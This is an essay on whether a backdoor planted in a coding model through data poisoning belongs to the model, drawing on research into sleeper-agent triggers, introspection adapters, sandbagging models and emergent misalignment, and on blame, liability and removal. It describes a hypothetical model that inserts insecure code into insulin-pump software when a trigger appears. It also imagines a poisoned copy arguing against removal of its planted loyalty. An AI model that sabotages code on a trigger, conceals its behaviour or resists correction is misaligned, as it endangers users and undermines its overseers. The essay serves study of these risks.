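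The method also requires someone to know what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues argue that every defence against a well-made backdoor requires this, since it leaves no trace until its trigger appears. M's developer suspects nothing and wouldn't know what to ask about. M might also name the wrong trigger in good faith. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the coding model found ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that many unplanted strings could make their poisoned models comply with harmful requests.

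Knowing the trigger helped to weaken the backdoor, however. Shen and colleagues took the model that complied with harmful requests and retrained it to refuse them even when its best guesses at the trigger were attached. The backdoor's success rate fell from 79% to about 5%. But the researchers, not the model, decided to remove the backdoor.

### Training models to confess

Other researchers train models to report behaviour that nobody has identified in advance. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave known behaviours, including 100 backdoors, to hundreds of copies of one model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The same adapter can be attached to new copies with unfamiliar behaviours.

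Researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method. In a separate test on nine models that answered harmful requests written in code, the adapter often revealed that the models would comply with harmful requests, but never that the requests had to be in code.

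Models with the adapter often falsely reported behaviours that had appeared in the adapter's training. For example, two models that secretly underperformed on tests reported something like this in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models without this behaviour also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in a hundred had the behaviour, a single such report would raise the probability that a model had it from 1% to only about 2%.

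In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a separate adapter for each suspect model. They ran the model on the data that gave it the behaviour, recorded how its activations differed from those on ordinary requests, and trained the adapter to reproduce that difference while the model answered questions about itself. They compared these adapters with an older one on seven hidden behaviours and one model without any. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The new adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, and the older one on 39%. The share of answers that claimed a false behaviour was 29% with the new adapters and 59% with the older one, though the improvement appeared smaller when human raters labelled the answers.

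The adapters learn by completing answers that begin by agreeing that something about the model is unusual, which pushes even an innocent model towards confessing to something. The scoring also didn't require a model to mention its trigger. A model that switched to French after a trigger succeeded if it said that it switches to French. By that standard, M would succeed by admitting that it sometimes writes insecure code. Shen and colleagues supplied the behaviour and asked for the trigger, so neither experiment shows that a model can work out both the behaviour and the trigger.

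A model may also know something and lie about it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes, and the models then also admitted hidden objectives when questioned. Detection scored 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. But these models had received their objectives as instructions, so they only had to be honest about them, whereas M would first have to find out that it had anything to admit.

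### Whose knowledge is it?

If a model can describe its backdoor only after special training, the training may have put the knowledge there. Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter mostly brings out something already present. In one model, adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a change that small could hardly contain descriptions of many different behaviours. They do not claim that the models introspect in the strict sense, which would require access to facts about themselves that could not be derived from their training data.

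Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether their adapters merely repeat the training data. They trained a new adapter at each of five stages as a model learned to switch to French in response to a trigger. At the two stages where the trigger had little effect, the model reported the behaviour on at most 8% of questions. Once the trigger worked reliably, the model did so on more than 50%. The training data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned to do.

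The information therefore seems to be in the model, but the model may not know it in the way it would need to in order to reject the disposition. A patient's blood contains information about her diabetes before a laboratory tests it, but she can't form an attitude toward the diabetes until she hears the result. M is in a similar position before anyone attaches an adapter, because its careful habits can't respond to information that doesn't reach them. Once M has the result, it doesn't matter much that it needed help, since people often learn of their own envy or prejudice from friends and can then sincerely disown it.

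If the developer removes the adapter, though, M will again say that it would never plant a flaw. Only M with the adapter attached has the knowledge, so the M that users interact with still lacks it.

### Shown their own harmful answers

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, came close to asking models to assess their own bad behaviour. They trained six versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each on a different kind of harmful data, and all six became more broadly harmful. They then showed each version one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give.

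The versions trained on bad financial, sporting and medical advice recognised their own very harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, and said in nearly every trial that they resembled a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always said they resembled an aligned one. The insecure-code version recognised its harmless answers 97% of the time but its very harmful ones only 14%, although it gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% of the questions.

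Weckauff and colleagues describe the second group as rejecting their harmful outputs. "Rejecting" may be too strong, because the models were asked which answer they would probably give, not whether they approved of it. Someone who doesn't recognise her own voice on a recording isn't rejecting what she said. The models also didn't always give harmful answers, so a model that chose a harmless alternative could sometimes have been right about its usual behaviour.

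These models had no triggers. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that some models have completely different personas depending on seemingly insignificant cues in the prompt, but their evidence is about the models' behaviour, not the models' reactions to it. It is unclear whether anyone has shown a backdoored model its own triggered output and compared its reactions with and without the trigger.

Researchers could do this with M by first deleting the string from the flawed code, so that asking about the code doesn't trigger the backdoor. Then they could put the string back and ask again. If M condemned the flaw both times, this would suggest that the string doesn't change its values. If M overlooked the flaw only when the string was present, the backdoor would seem to interfere with what M notices. If M saw the flaw but defended it when the string was present, the string would seem to change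 what M values, at least for that conversation. In some trials, the researchers should also tell M that another programmer wrote the code, since M might make excuses only for its own code.

### When the disavowal is trained too

M's developer trained it to be a careful assistant, and careful assistants condemn sabotage. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that models without an adapter tend to answer general questions about themselves by claiming to be helpful and harmless. They attribute this to character training. M would probably say the same whether or not it had a backdoor.

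Later training can also improve a model's description of itself more than its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. On scales from 0 to 1, the repair lowered the trivia models' average harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43, but it lowered their ratings of their own misalignment from 0.62 to 0.14. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models. The researchers scored harmfulness by the worst of ten answers, which raises the figure, but the models averaged only 0.07 on the same measure before the harmful training.

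The gap was much smaller for the code models, whose harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-ratings from 0.36 to 0.23. Vaugrante and colleagues also found that harmfulness and self-ratings rose and fell together across all their models, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so self-reports carry some information. But M, like the repaired models, received clean training after the poisoning, and that training may have taught it to describe itself as safer than it is.

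A confession is open to the same doubt, because a model that has learned to play a villain will say villainous things about itself without any access to its internal states, as Weckauff and colleagues point out. In an early analysis of activations, they found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly independent directions, so training could change either one without the other.

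M's rejection of sabotage would be more convincing if it affected what M did. Suppose the developer tells M that some unknown string may make it write flaws, and lets it send code to a human reviewer, though this would make it finish late. A model that rejects the disposition should use the reviewer, particularly for software that could hurt someone, and should still do so when the string is present. The evidence of rejection would also be stronger if the activations behind M's warnings appeared while it wrote a flaw. Training might also have taught M to ask for review. But if M asked in unfamiliar situations, and even when doing so set back its task, we would have much of the evidence we use to credit people with rejecting their own bad habits.

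### Learning where the disposition came from

Christman asks whether an agent would feel alienated from a trait on learning its origin. M needn't already know of its backdoor to pass or fail this test, because the developer can tell it. An unpoisoned twin, falsely told that it had the same backdoor, would presumably condemn the tendency in the same words, so M's condemnation isn't evidence that M has detected anything. It could still be evidence of M's attitude to sabotage, which is what the test is about. The test also requires the alienation to be more than verbal, which is harder to satisfy. A model that condemns the backdoor when told about it, but still ignores the reviewer whenever the string appears, hasn't clearly met this requirement.

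A philosopher who follows De Marco would say that the backdoor isn't M's own partly because M doesn't know about it and so has had no opportunity to deal with it. If the developer told M about the backdoor and gave it a workable way to resist, but M didn't try, M's history would begin to count in favour of the backdoor being its own. Just telling M what the trigger is wouldn't be enough, since M still couldn't change its own weights.

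On structural accounts, M's denial does little to show that the flaws aren't M's. Frankfurt and Watson would give little weight to what M says in another conversation, and Arpaly and Smith could attribute the flaws to M even if its denial is sincere.

The model trained on bad financial advice is a clearer case for a structural account. It gives harmful advice, recognises the advice as typical of itself and says it resembles a misaligned system. If further tests showed that it also approves of the advice, a structural theorist could call the disposition its own. A historical theorist could reply that the same brief training produced both the disposition and the approval, just as Sally's manipulators gave her the desire to kill George along with the values by which she judges that desire.

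## Who answers for the harm a backdoored model does?

Suppose a company uses M to write software for an insulin pump. The project contains the trigger string, so M adds a subtle flaw, which the company's reviewer misses. A pump then gives a patient an overdose that puts her in hospital. People will want to know who is to blame and who should pay for her treatment. M's developer will also have to decide what to do with M and how to describe it to its other customers. Knowing whether the backdoor is M's own would do much less to settle these questions than it might seem.

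### The outsider's guilt and everyone else's

The outsider who poisoned M's data is clearly to blame, but that doesn't by itself leave less blame for M or its developer, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and both keep reading, the presence of one doesn't halve the guilt of the other. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, says that responsibility for wrongdoing is "not a zero-sum affair". One person can be wholly responsible for a wrong even if someone else is partly responsible.

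De Marco and Cyr also doubt that responsibility passes from a victim to a manipulator. They mention that philosophers sometimes stipulate that the manipulator isn't a responsible agent, to check that readers aren't excusing the victim because they think the responsibility has passed to the manipulator. If the psychologists who changed Sally had been insane, they couldn't have taken over her guilt, but she would seem just as innocent.

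The outsider's guilt therefore doesn't excuse M. The effects of the poisoning might, for example if it left M unable to take account of the danger to the patient, but they would excuse M equally well if the poison had got into its data by accident. Whether an engineered agent can deserve blame at all is a separate dispute.

The developer's guilt depends on what the developer did and could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a person must have contributed causally to the outcome, been able to consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. M's developer freely chose the training data and released M, so the difficult question is whether the developer was able to consider the possible consequences.

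What people should have known changes over time. The encyclopedia entry describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, on the internet when such programs were new, and it spread much faster than he expected. One researcher asked whether the programmer had been negligent, given how little experience anyone had with worms, but few people would accept that excuse now. The same change may be happening with poisoning, since developers can now learn from Souly and colleagues how few documents an attacker may need. Even so, a careful developer might have missed this particular backdoor.

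Many other people contributed to the patient's overdose, including those who filtered the data, tested M or decided that one reviewer was enough for a medical device. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and poor investigation of earlier accidents. Researchers who studied the case found it hard to blame any single person. But several people could have acted differently, so this difficulty doesn't mean that nobody was to blame.

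If M had picked up the flaws from innocent tutorials and everyone had taken reasonable care, there might be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argues that this kind of "responsibility gap" grows as people become less able to control what computers do. The poisoned M is different because at least one person intended the harm, though investigators may never find out who wrote a few hundred anonymous web pages.

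### Who is in a position to blame M?

Someone can deserve blame even if a particular person lacks the standing to blame them. King recalls a television advertisement in which a father angrily asks his son where he learned to use drugs, and the son shouts that he learned by watching his father. The son may well deserve criticism, but the father has lost the standing to criticise him.

In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Patrick Todd argues against compatibilism by asking whether manipulators can justifiably blame the people they have set up to act badly. In the version King discusses, God has written a script for a deterministic world, and Ernie commits a selfish murder as the script requires. Ernie meets every condition that compatibilists set for responsibility, yet it seems absurd for God to blame him for playing his part. Todd thinks the best explanation is that determinism leaves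 Ernie without free will.

A compatibilist will want to reply that Ernie is to blame but that God is too involved to have the standing to blame him. Todd answers that people lose this standing through their involvement only if it was wrong or reduced the other person's freedom. In Todd's story, God did nothing wrong, because his script produces the best possible world, and compatibilists can't say that the script made Ernie unfree.

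King offers a counterexample. Charlie knows that his friend Linus is trying to lose weight and finds sweets hard to resist. He takes Linus to dinner next door to an ice cream shop, and afterwards Linus buys some ice cream. Linus chose freely, and Charlie may have done nothing wrong, perhaps because he reasonably expected Linus to resist. But if Charlie then scolded him, Linus could fairly object that Charlie had put the temptation in front of him. King also points out that if Ernie weren't blameworthy, nobody could properly blame him, but there seems to be a special problem with God blaming him. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* defends compatibilism with a related explanation, that the problem comes from the manipulator's intention that the victim do wrong.

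None of these philosophers discusses poisoned models, but their explanations have different implications for M's developer. If people lose standing to blame by intending the wrong, the outsider has lost it, but an honest developer has not, since it wanted M to write sound code. King's view allows many kinds of involvement to matter, so a developer that made and sold M might be badly placed to blame it. But unlike Charlie, who knew about the ice cream shop, an honest developer didn't know about the string. If the developer had ignored warnings about its data, even Todd would agree that it had lost its standing to accuse M of betraying users. The patient faces no such objection, so she is free to blame M if it can deserve blame.

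However, the outsider's lack of standing to blame M is a poor guide to whether the backdoor is M's own, because it would be outrageous for the outsider to condemn M for the flaws either way.

### Patty Hearst and the implanted guilty mind

Courts are unlikely to try M, but they have tried people who claimed that someone else had remade their minds. Emory (2010), in *Losing Your Head in the Washer*, reviews the main American cases and argues for a brainwashing defence, which no defendant had used successfully at the time.

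In February 1974 a radical group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped Patty Hearst, a nineteen-year-old newspaper heiress. She later testified that they had kept her blindfolded in a closet for days. Two months after the kidnapping, she announced that she had decided to stay and fight beside her captors, and she helped them rob a bank in San Francisco.

Her lawyers argued that she had taken part under duress, meaning that threats had forced her to, and they cited brainwashing in support. Their witnesses, according to Time's *Is Brainwashing an Excuse?*, included Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed prisoners of war after Korea, and Martin Orne, an expert on hypnosis. But duress usually requires an immediate threat, and brainwashed people tend to commit their crimes after the early, coercive stage is over. The prosecution called a man she had helped to kidnap, who said she had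 told him she was taking part willingly. It also pointed out that she still carried a gift from a group member she accused of raping her.

The jury convicted Hearst, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. President Carter commuted the sentence after she had served almost two years, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

In 2002, a teenager named Lee Boyd Malvo and an older man, John Muhammad, killed ten people around Washington. Muhammad had isolated Malvo, indoctrinated him and trained him to shoot. Malvo's lawyers argued that he was legally insane, which roughly means that a mental disease kept him from understanding what he was doing or that it was wrong. Defence experts testified that he had become little more than an extension of Muhammad. The prosecutors replied that Malvo had felt suicidal and had objected to the plans, which suggested he knew they were wrong.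 The jury convicted him but spared him the death penalty.

The prosecutors' reply would also be a problem for M. Frankfurt and Watson could treat M's condemnation of sabotage as a reason to call the backdoor foreign to M, but in an insanity trial the same condemnation would be evidence that M could tell right from wrong. M's lawyer would have to show that M could not access this knowledge while writing the flaw.

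In 2004 a federal appeals court considered a son's claim that his father had brainwashed him into taking part in murder. The judges found no version of the claim likely to help him. A coercion defence would fail because he had joined a conspiracy, and a separate brainwashing defence "probably is not recognized by the law". A jury would also be very unlikely to believe that he couldn't form an intention to kill. Courts have let experts testify about brainwashing, and lawyers can raise it when asking for a lighter sentence, but none of the cases Emory reviews ended in acquittal.

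Legal scholars have proposed going further. In the best-known proposal, *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind*, Delgado (1978) argued that a brainwashed person's mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require, may be "implanted", and offered criteria for deciding when a captor's state of mind has been transferred to a victim. This differs from duress. The Ninth Circuit's *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, a guide to instructing federal juries in California and other western states, makes clear that a person acting under duress can have mens rea, though the threat excuses her. Delgado's defence would depend on how the defendant came to have her intentions, so a defendant with the same intentions but no captor could not use it.

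Dressler (1979), in *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense*, warned in his subtitle of "courting a determinist legal system". This is a legal version of the overreach problem. If courts excuse Hearst because other people gave her the values she acted on, a defendant from a violent home can ask for the same excuse. Robinson, in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?*, tries to limit the defence to people whose experiences forced on them the beliefs and values that drove them towards the crime, and who couldn't reasonably have been expected to resist. A deprived childhood wouldn't usually be enough.

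Emory would limit the brainwashing defence differently, allowing it only if an indoctrinator substantially impaired the defendant's mind and the crime served the indoctrinator's goals. Natalie, whose values changed in a storm, could not then use this defence, though she might still plead ordinary insanity. Manipulator-focused views have the same difficulty with her case.

The verdicts are weak evidence about whether implanted values belong to the defendant. Juries may reject a brainwashing defense because they doubt that the brainwashing happened, and judges have practical reasons not to investigate where each defendant's values came from.

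### Who pays for the patient's treatment?

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed sum. Suppose the overdose costs the patient €200,000. If the pump maker pays her in full and then recovers €120,000 from M's developer, the pump maker bears the remaining €80,000.

The European Union's new product liability directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. To claim against the pump maker under the directive, the patient would have to show that the pump was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. The pump maker would owe her the same amount even if an outsider's tampering had contributed to the injury, though it could try to recover money from the outsider or from M's developer.

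A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense may fail here even if nobody could have detected the backdoor before its trigger appeared. The defect that hurt the patient was in the pump's code, where a competent reviewer might have found it without knowing anything about M.

Another EU law, the AI Act, deals with poisoning directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behavior. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with any pre-trained model they build on. This duty had not begun to apply by October 2026, and it probably wouldn't cover M anyway. The Act reserves the high-risk category for listed uses such as hiring and for safety parts of certain regulated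 products, and writing code for a pump doesn't make M a part of the pump. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess serious risks and protect their models against attack.

A company's duties under these laws don't depend on whether the backdoor expresses any of M's values. The maker of a defective pump owes the patient the same amount either way.

### How should a safety report describe M?

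M's developer could tell its customers that M is honest but carries a backdoor, or that M is dishonest when a certain string is present. Both descriptions fit everything M has done so far, but they suggest different remedies. Customers who read the first might block the string and go on trusting M with everything else. Customers who read the second would ask what else M does when the string is present, such as lying about test results, and whether other conditions make it dishonest too. They might want the developer to retrain M to be honest as well as remove its habit of planting flaws.

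Each description also goes beyond the evidence. Calling M honest apart from the backdoor assumes that it misbehaves only when the trigger string is present, which wasn't true of the models Saxena trained on bad financial advice. Calling M dishonest assumes it knows that the code it hands over is flawed. If the string keeps M from noticing the flaw, M is wrong about its code but isn't deceiving anyone.

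An engineer who discovers that a bridge's steel becomes brittle below −20°C can report the temperature and the load the bridge can bear without deciding whether it is a good bridge with a fault or a bad bridge in winter. Similarly, M's developer could report that M's flaw rate is 0.2% without the string and 95% with it. An overall average would mislead a customer who uses the string in every project. The developer should also state whether M recognises its flaws while the string is present, whether the string changes anything besides code, and which of these nobody has tested. M's assurance that it would never plant a flaw doesn't belong in the report as evidence of safety.

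The developer should report separately what it knows about the backdoor's origin. Evidence of an attack would matter to other companies that had used the same web pages. But the trigger string alone wouldn't be evidence of an attack, since models can pick up triggers by accident.

### Would removing the backdoor restore M?

A harmful disposition is just as dangerous whether or not it is M's own. The patient would have received the same overdose in either case, so the developer should withdraw M or block the string before anyone settles whose disposition it is. A backdoor unconnected to M's character may even be harder to detect, because tests of that character wouldn't reveal any sign of it.

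Removal may also be incomplete. The backdoor that Shen and colleagues weakened still worked about 5% of the time. If M's rate of triggered flaws fell only to 5%, it would still be 25 times its rate of ordinary flaws.

Suppose the developer removes the backdoor completely. If M was poisoned in an update after its release, the developer may still have the earlier weights, and going back to them would return M to its earlier state, without whatever else it learned in the update. If M was poisoned during pretraining, there is no clean M to go back to. We could still call the removal a repair, as when a surgeon repairs a heart defect present from birth. But this requires a standard for how M ought to be, and the obvious one is the developer's declared purpose. By that standard, removing the backdoor from a backdoored copy made for a security team to practise on would break that copy.

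The accounts of ownership disagree more sharply about people. If the psychologists returned to Sally after the murder and gave her back her old values while she slept, most history-sensitive accounts would imply that they had restored her own values. On a structural account, her murderous values had become her own, so the psychologists would have altered her a second time, and this time she would have objected.

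On a structural account, the answer for M depends on how well integrated the backdoor is. If the backdoor is cut off from everything M values, removing it doesn't change M's character, no matter when the poisoning happened. But in the copy loyal to Corvid, the loyalty may explain much of what the model does, including its careful work for ordinary customers, so removing it would change what the model stands for and might also weaken its good habits. On a manipulator-focused view, removing a planted loyalty would free the copy from the attacker's plan only by putting it more fully under the developer's plan.

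The answer also depends on what M is. If M is a particular set of weights, any retraining replaces it with a different model. If M is a single conversation, the one that produced the pump's code is over, and the developer can only change how later conversations begin.

Calling the second operation an alteration would make it harder to justify in Sally's case, because she has a say in what happens to her mind. It is far less clear whether a model could have a similar claim, and developers change models' values in ordinary updates without asking them. The original M would presumably endorse the removal, at least when the string was absent. Corvid's copy might argue against losing its loyalty. The developer should remove that loyalty anyway to protect the people whose software the copy sabotages, but it couldn't claim that the copy itself would endorse the removal.
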